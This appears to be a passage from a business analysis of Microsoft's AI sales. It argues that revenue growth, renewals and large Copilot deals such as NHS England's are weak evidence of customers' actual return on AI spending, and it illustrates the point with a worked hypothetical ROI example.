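In November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft announced new products, including the wider cost controls and the improvement loop for Foundry described earlier. These tools might raise a customer's return, but they are not measurements of it.

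Microsoft has not published a return on its own AI spending. In July, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked Hood how the ROI on current capital spending compared with a year earlier. Hood said that her way of calculating it had not changed and that she had become more confident, but she gave no figure. Outsiders can't calculate the return from the accounts, because the same computing capacity serves Azure customers and Copilot, and Microsoft does not divide its assets between its business segments.

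### Why sales growth does not measure customers' returns

The increase in revenue per token shows how Microsoft's return differs from its customers' return. When customers switch to a more expensive model, Microsoft's revenue per token rises, and so does their cost. Customers benefit only if the better model does enough extra work to cover the higher price, but Azure's growth rate is the same whether or not it does.

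In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $1 million a year on Microsoft's AI services and get $1.2 million in benefits, for an ROI of 20%. The next year, both spend $1.5 million, so Microsoft's revenue from each grows by 50%. The first company's benefits double to $2.4 million, and its ROI rises to 60%. The second company's benefits reach only $1.35 million, and its ROI falls to −10%.

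Renewals are better evidence of customer benefit than first purchases, because the customer has tried the product. A company that has measured its results and still renews presumably expects the benefit to exceed the cost. But many companies can't fully measure their costs and returns, and others may renew because they fear falling behind or would find it too expensive to leave.

Contracts also delay the effect of customers' disappointment on Microsoft's revenue. At the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had committed to $677 billion of future purchases, with an average duration of 2.3 years. A customer that is disappointed in its first year may still be paying in its second, so revenue could keep growing for some time after customers' opinions begin to change.

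A large Copilot sale is weak evidence of the buyer's return. Nadella told investors in July that NHS England, Copilot's largest healthcare customer, was giving it to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial in which it saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. At $30 per person per month, the licences would cost about $182 million a year, although a customer of that size has probably negotiated a lower price. Microsoft can record the revenue as soon as it provides the service, but the NHS's return depends on how much of the time saving it achieves.
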